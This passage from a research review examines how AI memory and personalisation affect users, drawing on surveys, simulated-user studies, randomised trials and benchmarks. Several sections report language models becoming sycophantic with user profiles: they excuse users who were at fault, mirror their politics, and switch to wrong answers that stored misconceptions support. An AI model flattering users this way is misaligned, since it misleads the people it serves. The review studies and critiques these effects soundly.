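After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI. For each, they said whether it would make the AI more useful, leave them in control and feel comfortable. Kirk and colleagues averaged the answers into one score from 0 to 100.

| What the AI learns from | Kind | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions from the user | Active | 76 |
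| The user's ratings of replies | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographic details | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | Passive | 36 |

The active methods averaged 74.2 and the passive ones 52.5. The passive average includes a camera that watches the user's face, an unusual feature for a chat assistant. Learning from chat history, the basis of an inferred profile, did considerably better than the passive average suggests. Participants rated it nearly as useful as written instructions (71 against 77) but much lower for control (58 against 74).

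Some of that gap may depend on the product the survey described, an AI that has access to all past conversations and learns from them implicitly. The survey didn't cover a written profile that the user could read and correct, which might have scored better on control. But profiles often include claims about personality, and participants were much less willing to accept an AI that learns from those.

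### Replacing each participant with a simulation

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a simulated twin of each participant. GPT-4o played the twin, using the person's demographic details and their own statements about their values and how an AI should behave. In one version, the twin read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In another, it received only the topic instructions, held its own conversations with the models and then ranked them.

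The twins reproduced the group's average preferences very well. The researchers used each set of rankings to estimate how strongly the group favoured each model. The estimates from the twins' rankings correlated with those from people's rankings at 0.99 when the twins read real conversations and at 0.98 when they held their own conversations. However, there are only four models and two are clearly ahead, so a simulated user that merely shares the common taste for longer and more agreeable replies would get most of the group's preferences right.

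Individual agreement was much lower. The measure is Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs, and if C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D are in the opposite order, then

τ = (C − D) / 6.

Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones −1, and random ones average 0. People aren't perfectly consistent, so Kirk and colleagues also compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own 0–100 ratings in the same round.

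The table adds a simple rule that ignores the user and always gives the average human ranking: personal, pooled, generic, prompted. Its score follows from how often people prefer one model to another. A pair that 59% of people put in the average order contributes 0.59 − 0.41, or 0.18. Over all six pairs, the rule scores

(0.02 + 0.18 + 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.28 + 0.14) / 6 = 0.18.

| Source of the ranking | Average τ | Same favourite as the participant |
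|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 25% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Average ranking for everyone (calculated) | 0.18 | about 31% |
| Twin that read the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The twin that held its own conversations agreed with its participant less than a rule that uses no information specific to the participant, though the rule had the advantage of being given the average ranking in advance. The twin that read the real conversations did slightly better than the rule, but it could detect which replies were longer or more specific in each round. None of the simulated conditions gave GPT-4o a stranger's description for comparison, so it isn't clear that the participant's own details helped.

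For personalisation, a simulated user's preferences need to match those of the individual it represents. A company choosing one model for all its customers needs only their average preference, which a simulation might supply. But a profile is useful only where a person wants something different from most people. If Nora likes short replies and most people like long ones, a simulated Nora who prefers long replies will help to reproduce the average but will be wrong about her. A developer who used this simulation to tune Nora's profile would move it towards what most people like.

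The twins strongly favoured whichever model came first in their prompt. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best only 7% of the time, while for real participants the figure was between 23% and 29% for each of the four positions. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, so this bias averaged out and no model gained overall. But in any single round, a model's position could easily outweigh the information the twin had about its participant.

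The twins also talked differently from real people. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5.4 rated their messages 2.3 for naturalness and real people's 7.3. The twins flattered the models more (3.4 against 1.2) and often repeated phrases from their own descriptions, which real people rarely did (3.6 against 1.4). This repetition would make their preferences unusually easy to infer, as with the invented users in benchmarks. Many twins chose stock debates such as universal basic income, while real participants also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news.

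Conversations also developed differently with real and simulated users. When a real user became more agreeable, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic, and the user then became slightly more agreeable in turn. With simulated users, the model's reply to increased agreeableness tended to be less sycophantic. A test with simulated users could therefore miss sycophancy that builds up with real ones.

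GPT-4o was already an old model when the study came out, and Kirk and colleagues point to newer simulators trained on real people's behaviour, which may do better. A reasonable first test is whether they can predict one person's ranking better than the average ranking does.

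## A five-day randomised trial of memory summaries

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people come to like, trust or confide in an assistant that remembers them, which a single session like the one in PRISM-X can't show. They had 992 people talk to an assistant about their relationships once a day for five days. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic. On the first day, for example, participants described what they valued in a healthy relationship, and on the last they planned a difficult conversation with someone.

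Everyone first completed an intake survey about their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group's assistant started each day with no information from earlier sessions. The memory group's assistant received the rolling summary of earlier sessions. From the first day, the survey group's assistant had a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the person's survey answers. Participants did not learn which group they were in until the end.

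### What random assignment and daily ratings add

People who turn on an assistant's memory may feel closer to it because of the memory, or because they already liked the assistant and were more willing to let it remember them. Random assignment removes this problem because the groups then differ only by chance in everything except the assistant. Dropouts could reintroduce the bias if people who disliked being remembered left the memory group. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and dropout rates were similar across the three groups. The researchers excluded another seven people who failed both attention checks.

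Daily ratings separate the effect of memory from that of getting used to the assistant. In the control group, whose assistant remembered nothing, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale. If every participant had used an assistant with memory, researchers would probably have attributed a rise like this to memory.

The statistical model for the daily ratings makes the separation explicit. Leaving out the survey group, which has its own two terms, person i's rating t days after the first session is

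rating = a + b M_i + (c + g M_i) t + u_i + v_i t + e_it,

where M_i is 1 in the memory group and 0 in the control group. The gap at the start is b, the control group's daily growth is c, and g is the extra growth with memory. The terms u_i and v_i allow each person their own level and growth, and e_it is day-to-day noise. A single comparison on the last day would give only b + 4g. It could not distinguish a gap that existed from the start from one that opened with use.

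### How small an effect the trial could detect

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread. When d is 0.30, a random member of the higher-scoring group has a 58% chance of outscoring a random member of the other group.

The standard deviation in this formula is normally the spread across people. Akbulut and colleagues instead divided by the standard deviation of e, the variation left after the model accounts for each person's usual level, which makes the effects on daily ratings look larger. For willingness to act on the assistant's advice, the memory group's starting gap was −0.34 points and the standard deviation of e was about 0.97, so they report a d of −0.35. Including the variance between people (1.29) raises the standard deviation to about 1.49 and gives a more conventional d of −0.23.

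The researchers planned for 380 people per group, enough for at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30, but analysed about 330 per group. A simple comparison between two groups of that size would still usually detect an effect of 0.30, but it would miss a true effect of 0.15 about half the time, so the trial could have missed small benefits or harms.

### Noticed, but not more useful

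After the last session, participants rated statements such as "The AI assistant seemed to know me well". On a seven-point scale, the memory group gave ratings 0.80 points higher than the control group, and the survey group 0.94 points higher. Participants evidently noticed the personalisation, so a lack of awareness can't explain why it didn't change other ratings.

The table gives each group's difference from the control group as the d reported in the paper. The researchers committed in advance to testing the preregistered outcomes, and they corrected those results for the number of tests. They did not correct the exploratory results.

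| Outcome | Status | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the assistant knew them | Check | 0.67, significant | 0.79, significant |
| Closeness, at the start | Preregistered | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Regret about sharing | Preregistered | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Self-rated depth of conversation, at the start | Preregistered | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Preregistered | 0.05 | 0.07 |
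| Comfort asking an expert, relative to a chatbot | Preregistered | not significant | 0.29, significant |
| Competence, at the start | Exploratory | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Appropriateness, at the start | Exploratory | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Usefulness, extra growth per session | Exploratory | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Willingness to act on advice, at the start | Exploratory | −0.35, significant | −0.41, significant |
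| Plausible suggestions accepted | Exploratory | 0.17, significant | 0.10 |
| Counted self-disclosures, extra growth per session | Exploratory | 0.08, significant | not reported |

All three groups found the assistant more useful and more competent as the days passed, at about the same rate. The memory group averaged 0.03 points higher than the control group on closeness over the five sessions, with a margin of error of about 0.25. A caption in the paper suggests that survey profiles may increase regret and that memory makes the assistant seem less creepy, but neither difference was significant.

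The paper reports roughly 35 exploratory comparisons with the control group. One or two would reach significance by chance, and eight did. If the correction used for the preregistered outcomes were also applied here, three would remain significant. In two of these, the personalised groups were less willing to act on advice than the control group. In the third, the memory group ended the week less convinced than the control group that seeking advice from AI is acceptable. The results for self-disclosure and plausible suggestions would no longer be significant.

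### Paperclips and human advisers

The result for plausible suggestions comes from a task after the last session. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and expected a bonus for each one that was physically possible. An assistant offered 20 prepared suggestions, half of them supposedly impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The preregistered measure of over-reliance was the number of impossible suggestions people copied, which hardly differed between groups. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions, which is not over-reliance if the suggestions are good. Everyone saw the same list, which did not draw on the summaries, so any effect would have to come from trust built up earlier in the week. The list is also open to dispute because it counts replacing a compass needle as impossible, though a magnetised paperclip can do that.

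A personalised group differed from the control group on only one preregistered outcome, comfort with human advisers. Before and after the trial, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for personal advice. Compared with the control group, the survey group ended 0.07 points less comfortable with chatbots and about 0.23 points more comfortable with experts. The significant result is the 0.30-point contrast between these two differences.

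Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers held steady in the survey group but fell over the week in the other two groups. They suggest that an assistant working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person, but this is a guess. Every group talked to an AI for five days, so the trial cannot show whether the conversations caused the fall.

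### Did memory make people say more?

A Gemini model counted participants' disclosures of feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts. The count rose by 0.25 per session in the memory group and by 0.16 in the control group. Over the week, the memory group averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation and the control group 3.04, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

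Memory mainly increased the number of opinions and personal experiences that participants shared. The counting rules treat calling a film terrible as a self-disclosure, so a higher count need not mean that people revealed anything private. Participants' ratings of how deep or intimate the conversations were did not differ between groups. They may have shared more without noticing, or what they added may not have been very personal.

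Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, describe a way memory could have this effect. They simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from American census data, who talked to assistants over 80 sessions. In the first session, when there was nothing to remember, users stated or confirmed an attribute in about 14% of their messages with or without memory. In later sessions, the share still did not differ in users' opening messages, but after the assistant had replied it was 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without. Typically, the assistant took an earlier detail for granted in its reply, and the user confirmed it and sometimes added to it.

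The same process can preserve errors. The simulated users usually didn't correct an assumption, and the next summary sometimes recorded it, although the summariser was told to record only what the user had said. If an assistant recommended a French film and Nora didn't object, her next profile might treat her interest in French as confirmed. Kaneko and colleagues found few wrong details among those carried forward, but their users were language models with complete descriptions of themselves. In a pilot with eight real people, memory also made it possible to infer more attributes.

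### The first session, with nothing to remember

The groups differed most in their willingness to act on advice, apart from the check on whether people noticed the personalisation. After each session, participants rated their agreement with "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today". At the start, the memory group scored 0.34 points below the control group and the survey group 0.39 points below. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when an assistant seems to know them before they have built any rapport.

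That could explain the survey group's result but not the memory group's, because in the first session the memory group's assistant had no summary or other information about the user. It did have the instruction to personalise. According to a footnote in the paper, the different instructions may explain the gap.

The instructions called the model "a personalised AI assistant" with access to the user's personal context, and said that very few of its replies should be generic. A model without that context might overemphasise the few things the user has just said in order to comply. The instructions also told the model to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotional situations. The printed control prompt has no such line, although the researchers say that after a pilot they changed the instructions in all conditions to prevent emotional escalation. If the control assistant really lacked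 it, the gap may have more to do with tone than with personalisation. For instance, a more emotional assistant might make its advice seem more urgent.

The estimate of −0.34 for the first session is also indirect, because it is the starting value of a straight line fitted to all five days. That session's own ratings contribute only 60% of the estimate. The rest comes from later days, when the memory group did have summaries. Comparing the first session's ratings alone would test the instruction more cleanly.

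If the instruction has its own effect, it affects every comparison between the memory and control groups. By the last session, the survey group had closed about half of its gap in willingness to act on advice. The memory group had closed about a quarter, which is indistinguishable from no change. The instruction may therefore have kept this rating low all week, while the summaries had no effect on it. The growth in self-disclosure is harder to explain this way, since the instruction stayed the same while the summaries grew. Another group with the instruction but no summaries would have separated the effects of the instruction from those of the summaries.

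People may be slightly more likely to follow an assistant's advice when it has personal information about them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,302 British adults had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of those whose assistant had personal information about them said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose assistant had none. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 8 percentage points.

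The information in that trial included answers to questions about the kind of problem the person wanted to discuss, which is probably more useful for advice than a general description of their life. Participants also reported what they had done rather than what they intended to do. These reports may overstate how often people followed advice, since 59.5% of a control group that had chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the assistant's advice. People whose assistant had personal information reported higher wellbeing than those whose assistant had none. But Luettgau and colleagues found no long-term benefit to wellbeing from discussing a problem with the assistant compared with chatting about hobbies.

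### Four weeks and four months

An earlier trial tested memory for longer and on more people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a Llama model every weekday for four weeks, about either their emotional life or British politics. The main experiment made the model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activations. The researchers also randomly gave half the participants an assistant with memory. This assistant received daily and weekly summaries written by GPT-4o and an instruction to use them, so this trial also can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the instruction.

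People noticed the memory. When asked whether the assistant seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory did not change how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the assistant, and it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

Memory slightly changed what people thought they were talking to. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, it moved the average rating 3 points towards friend. It also raised ratings of how conscious AI assistants seem by 4.5 points. Making the model warm instead of cold moved these ratings more, by 14 and 11 points respectively. Warmth also made the assistant seem 13 points more personalised to people who had no memory feature. As in PRISM-X, people could feel known by an assistant that had no information about them.

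The null results for appeal in this trial make it less likely that the DeepMind trial had too few people or days to detect an effect. But people in both trials were paid to hold conversations they might not otherwise have had. In the DeepMind trial, everyone discussed relationships, with a new topic each day, and the assistant had instructions not to refer to earlier sessions when introducing the topic. By the last day, the summary covered only four conversations, few enough for a person to remember too. It had little time to go out of date or to carry an error from one subject to another. Akbulut and colleagues also note that they tested information people had stated, not traits a model had inferred about them.

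*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) followed 40 people for four months as they wrote about whatever they liked to an AI diary companion. Every session included a summary of earlier conversations, and randomly chosen sessions also included original messages from the past. Unlike the DeepMind trial, this design compares each person's sessions with one another, so lasting differences between people don't affect the result. With more history, the model's accuracy on existing tests of recall rose from 19.7% to 70.1%, but users' satisfaction barely changed. Since every session had the summary, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

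Perhaps satisfaction stayed flat because earlier conversations seldom came up. Sumida and colleagues found that about once in every 73 user messages, a user invoked or reacted to the assistant's memory, or the assistant brought up the past itself. In 48 sessions where users referred to something from an earlier conversation or tested whether the assistant remembered it, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the reply showed that it did. This is a correlation in a small sample, and the study did not randomise whether the assistant responded well. But if memory helps only at such moments, an average over whole conversations will mostly reflect replies that didn't need it.

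## Side effects of profiles: flattery, irrelevance and narrowing

People in the long trials noticed when an assistant remembered them, but they didn't find the assistant more useful. Memory can also make a reply worse in ways the user is unlikely to notice. The assistant may take the user's side in a quarrel the user started, mention their job when answering a maths question, or leave out good options that don't fit their known tastes. Users' ratings are a poor way to detect these faults, so researchers mostly use test questions with a known answer or have an LLM judge look for them.

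### Siding with people who were in the wrong

Jain and colleagues tested for sycophancy with the chat histories of their 38 students, who had sent GPT 4.1 Mini an average of 90 messages each. Five models then answered ten requests for advice from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose cases in which the forum had blamed the poster, and rewrote them so that any student could have written them. One ended "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?"

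GPT-4o scored the replies, labeling one sycophantic only if it contained no suggestion, however mild, that the user had done anything wrong. On a sample of 300 replies, these labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The table gives the share of replies that were sycophantic when the model had no context, and the change in percentage points when it had the student's raw history or a profile written from that history.

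| Model | No context | Raw history | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

With a profile, Gemini found no fault with the user in about three quarters of its replies, up from less than a third without one. The changes come from a regression with separate terms for men and for liberals. As the equation is printed, the main figures describe only the eight participants who were neither. None of the separate terms was significant, so the rise was probably similar for the others, but the average for all 38 may differ somewhat from these figures.

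The researchers also tried long conversations unrelated to the student, which raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because it produced nonsense with 55% of the unrelated conversations and 38% of the real histories, and the researchers excluded those cases.

A second test measured political mirroring. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy that the US government could adopt on subjects such as immigration and taxes, once with a student's raw history and once without. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference, but it did matter when the model could infer the student's politics. Students rated Claude's guess about their views as at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT 4.1 Mini's in 71%.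 When the guess was very accurate, ratings were higher than when the model declined to guess, by 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

This test did not include profiles. A profile that states someone's politics outright might produce more mirroring, since the model wouldn't have to infer them. Mirroring is less clearly a fault here than in the quarrels, because there are many reasonable policies on immigration and the model had to pick one.

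### Content, instruction or mere context

Adding a profile gave the model information about the student, an instruction to personalise its reply and a longer prompt. Length can't explain much of the rise in sycophancy, since the unrelated conversations were far longer than the profiles and had less effect on Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini. Information alone doesn't explain it either, since the raw histories contained everything the profiles were based on but raised Claude's sycophancy by only 2 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may matter more than the information about the user. They did not test the instruction with an empty or swapped profile, which would have settled the question.

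A larger experiment at Meta did use swapped profiles. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with one particular invented user. Their grader counts agreement as a fault only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. It matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 replies. The table shows the change in the rate of inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, with different material before the message. The long conversations had about 32,000 tokens.

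| Material in front of the message | Change |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| Another user's profile | little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| A long personal conversation, from this user or another | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The user's own profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 |
| The user's own profile, then a conversation with the same user | +3.53 |

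The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another person's profile had little effect, so a profile has to fit the message to increase agreement much, perhaps because a fitting profile seems to support the claim. For example, if a user's profile says she has kept bees for years and she claims that bees can't sting in the rain, the model may give her claim more credit than a stranger's.

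It is harder to explain why another user's conversation increased agreement when another user's profile did not. Perhaps the personal conversations contained friendly, accommodating replies, and the models continued in the same manner.

The profile also had less effect when it was farther from the message. Placing it before the technical conversation raised agreement by 3.87 points compared with the conversation alone, a little over half the effect of placing it directly before the message. This may help explain why most models in the student experiment reacted more to a short profile than to a raw history, which spread the same information over tens of thousands of tokens.

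However, the advice requests came from strangers on Reddit and had no particular connection with the students' profiles, so a close fit between profile and message can't explain the 45-point rise for Gemini. The instruction to personalise is a more likely cause, although the profiles may also have described the students in flattering terms. An experiment that varied the instruction and the profile independently could separate the two possible causes.

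Training on preference pairs can also make a model more sycophantic, as it did in *PRISM-X*. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest preference for agreeable replies in three datasets of such pairs.

### Advisers and debating partners

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) provides the main evidence against a simple link between profiles and sycophancy. GPT-4o wrote 500 personas from randomly drawn traits such as age, education and personality. The researchers added one to each prompt, with no instruction about how to use it. GPT-4o-mini compared each model's tailored reply with its generic one. The table shows how often, averaged over nine models, GPT-4o-mini judged the tailored reply to have more of each quality, so 50% means no difference.

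| Quality | Personal advice | Quarrels where the user was at fault | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% | |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% | |
| Accepting the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% | |
| Openness to the user's opinion | | | 70.4% |

Personas made advice warmer and less direct, but with eight of the nine models they also made replies more likely to challenge the user's framing of the problem. A reply to someone who wants to make a partner less jealous, for example, might include a question about whether jealousy is the real problem. In the quarrels, which came from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, personas had no consistent effect on who got the blame. Since these prompts contained no instruction to personalise, this result also suggests that the instruction helped cause the rise among the students' profiles. The comparison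 is loose, though, because the models, profiles and scoring all differed.

The extra independence in advice may or may not be good for the user. The traits were random, so a model that used them to reinterpret a problem was relying on facts unrelated to the person who asked. A model told that the user is anxious may attribute almost any problem to that anxiety. The judge recorded whether a reply challenged the user's framing but not whether the challenge was right.

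In the debates, the model defended a position and the user replied "I strongly disagree with your argument", without giving a reason. In tests with one model, Qwen 3 235B, irrelevant neutral text left the comparison at 50.0% when the user disagreed, but demographic details alone raised it to 83.5% and a full persona to 84.5%.

Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen, in which personas changed the tone more clearly than the outcome. They counted how often the defender abandoned its position, and giving it a persona of its opponent made no significant difference. The defender gave in more often only when the opponent also argued from invented personal experience. Much of the pressure then came from what the opponent wrote during the debate, which a stored profile doesn't control.

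### Memories that leave out the correction

Suppose Nora tells an assistant that microwaving vegetables destroys all their vitamins, and the assistant explains that it doesn't. A memory tool might save only "Believes that microwaving destroys vitamins". When Nora later asks for the healthiest way to cook broccoli, the model's prompt includes her mistake but not the correction.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory tools for this problem. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science or medicine, or a moral principle that would excuse bad behaviour. A model then answered a related multiple-choice question. To calculate the sycophancy rate, they took the questions the model answered correctly without any context and measured the share on which it switched to the wrong answer that the user's belief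 supported.

GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions when its prompt contained the full chat. When the prompt instead contained memories extracted from that chat, it switched on 41.2% with Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. The increase was much smaller on science and medicine questions, from 1.1% with the full chat to between 2.6% and 3.7% with the memory tools. Other models showed the same pattern. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2% on the moral questions with Mem0.

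The researchers then varied the assistant's behaviour in the original chat. With Mem0, the rate was similar whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With Zep, criticism reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. These results make sense if Mem0 mainly records what the user says, since it would then keep the user's change of mind but lose the assistant's objection.

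A chat can be shortened without losing the correction. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's facts with a prose summary of about the same length that recorded what each side had said. The rate on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. On a separate recall test, accuracy was 75.7% with summaries and 73.6% with Mem0. But the researchers don't recommend summaries as a finished solution, because theirs had no way to reconcile new information with old, and contradictions would build up over a long history. Using prose isn't enough by itself, either. The profiles in the student experiment were also prose, but the prompt for them asked only about the user's personality.

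How a prompt labels its contents also affects the replies. The sycophancy rate was 31.2% when the extracted facts were labeled as available memories and 20.0% when the same facts were labeled as earlier chat. In *RealCompanion*, the heading "retrieved memories" similarly made models draw on the past more often.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven memory systems on five tasks. In one task, the invented user's preference conflicts with verified evidence from the same history, for example when the user's favourite laptop has worse specifications than another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the right answer 59.7% of the time when given the full history. With memory systems, its accuracy ranged from 84.3% for a simple search of past messages to 0.7% for a product called SuperMemory.

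Some systems failed because they lost the evidence. In tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the system LightMem supplied the preference without the evidence in 89% of cases, and the model answered none of them correctly. The system A-Mem always supplied both, but Qwen3-8B answered correctly only 26% of the time.

Extraction isn't the only problem, because the full history lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on plain factual questions about as much as the memory systems did. Its accuracy was 74.3% with no memory, 61.7% with the full history and between 56.3% and 63.4% with the memory systems.

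Even an accurate, relevant memory can mislead. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is a cardiologist. The assistant can reasonably use technical language, but the user's profession is no reason to recommend treatment A if the evidence about a patient favours treatment B. When all the memories for a question were accurate and relevant, adding them reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The percentages are consistent with a test of just 75 questions, 14 of which changed in this way. The questions also came from benchmarks designed to expose misuse of memory, so errors would be rarer in ordinary use.

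### Profiles in answers that don't need them

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured irrelevant personalisation, narrowing and sycophancy in 13 models. Each test user had a profile of ten attributes, including age, health, economic status and emotional state. Some profiles came from Reddit posts and others were invented. The models answered each question using the profile, past conversations retrieved for that question, both or neither. The table gives the published scores averaged over the 13 models. Higher scores mean less of the side effect.

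| Measure | Neither | Retrieved conversations | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100.0 | 95.4 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
| Including useful options | 81.3 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Resisting the user's bias | 86.9 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

Profiles did more harm than retrieved conversations on all three measures. But the comparison is uneven, because a router first decided whether a question needed past conversations, while the profile was always in the prompt. The difference in the first row may therefore reflect the benefit of leaving personal information out more than the effect of profiles as a format. Scores also varied widely between models. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 for avoiding irrelevant details and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0.

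These intrusions seldom made an answer wrong. Adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3% on benchmark questions in maths, common sense and general knowledge. More often, a model added advice to a factual answer or mentioned the user's circumstances for no reason. Annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study were almost indifferent to explicit mentions of an attribute, so judges may penalise some of these intrusions more than users would. Users are likely to mind an irrelevant reference to their mental health more than one to their hobby.

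Memory tools add to the problem because they usually retrieve something, whether or not it is relevant. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked questions unrelated to a user's history, and the tools they tested still retrieved many memories. GPT-4o-mini's score for avoiding unneeded personal references fell from 99.9 without memory to between 38.0 and 77.6 with it, depending heavily on the tool. The near-perfect score without memory is expected, since the model then has nothing personal to mention. The simplest tool, which searches past messages, caused the least trouble.

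Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each part of a prompt influences the next word. In the models they examined, retrieved memories received more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. This fits the finding that models treat far more attributes as relevant than people do.

The sycophancy scores in the table need careful interpretation. For questions of opinion, the judge marked down a tailored reply if it leaned further towards the user's preferences than a generic reply did. When Wang and colleagues reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the replies switched to the opposite side, which is strong evidence that a profile's content can steer a reply. Whether this steering is a fault depends on the question, since a user who asks for a restaurant recommendation wants the reply to follow their preferences.

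### Fewer options

To measure narrowing, Wang and colleagues asked models 100 open-ended questions on behalf of 50 personas, collected all the suggested options, and marked which would be useful to each persona. Replies included 81.3% of the useful options on average without user information, but 43.5% with a profile. The omissions varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health, often along stereotyped lines. However, the measure counts every omission as a loss, so a reply with the three best options for a user would score lower than a long list containing those three and ten weaker ones.

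In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took preferences from 1,000 real conversations and, for each preference, wrote a question about the same kind of choice in a different situation. For example, someone who likes to write one type of cloud program in Python might later ask which language to use for something else. Python would be a reasonable suggestion, but so would several other languages.

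Each model answered every question ten times, and an LLM judge grouped the replies that amounted to the same suggestion. If p_j is the share of replies in group j, the variety of the replies is their entropy:

H = −Σ_j p_j log2 p_j.

Ten replies split five, three and two among three suggestions have an entropy of 1.49. If nine make the same suggestion and one makes another, the entropy is 0.47. GPT-6-Sol's replies had an average entropy of 1.46 with no memory, 1.39 with the full history and 0.67 with Mem0. Across six models and five memory systems, entropy was 34.7% lower with a memory system than with the full history. All ten replies made the same suggestion in about 34% of cases with a memory system, compared with 6% without memory and 9.5% with the full history.

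The models still gave varied answers when they read a user's entire history, but they lost much of that variety when a tool selected the relevant parts. Among these tools, Mem0 reduced variety the most and MemoryOS the least. The loss was generally smaller when the history contained more unrelated conversations, so people who use an assistant for many different things may be less affected.

The test design makes the loss look larger than it would be in everyday use, because Tan and colleagues kept only questions that produced varied answers without memory, and every history contained a preference relevant to the question. A user also normally asks once and sees one reply, not ten. The loss matters most for someone who keeps returning for ideas or news. The paper gives the example of a person who once complained about immigration and then repeatedly gets negative stories about foreigners.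 Across a whole population, profiles could instead increase variety, because users with different tastes may get more varied suggestions than they would if everyone got the generic reply.

### What the fixes cost

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. When Bensal and colleagues told it that memories might be opinions or misconceptions, the sycophancy rate on the moral questions with Mem0 fell from 41.0% to 26.5%, and accuracy on the recall test fell by one point. Xiang and colleagues found that, with the full history, telling DeepSeek to use memory only when appropriate raised its accuracy by 31.6 points when preferences conflicted with evidence. But on questions where it should have used a preference, accuracy fell more than in Bensal's recall test, by 13 to 21 points across the set-ups. Averaged over all five tasks, the warning raised accuracy by 5.2 points with the full history and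 slightly lowered it with each of the three memory systems tested.

Asking the model "Are you sure?" after it had answered lowered average accuracy by 9.9 to 27.7 points, perhaps because the model treated the question as a sign that the user was unhappy with the answer.

Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation is more promising. Bensal and colleagues relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would store them too. Sycophancy on the moral questions fell to 20.3% and recall improved slightly. But Mem0 then recorded the assistant's correction as the user's belief. Nora's profile might list both the belief that microwaving destroys vitamins and the belief that it doesn't. A tool that stored who said what could avoid this.

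Wang and colleagues had five models first consider whether the profile and memories were necessary, and then answer. The table shows their average scores, where 100 is again the best.

| Measure | Before reflection | After reflection | No user information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 52.9 | 90.8 | 99.9 |
| Including useful options | 35.1 | 43.2 | 80.5 |
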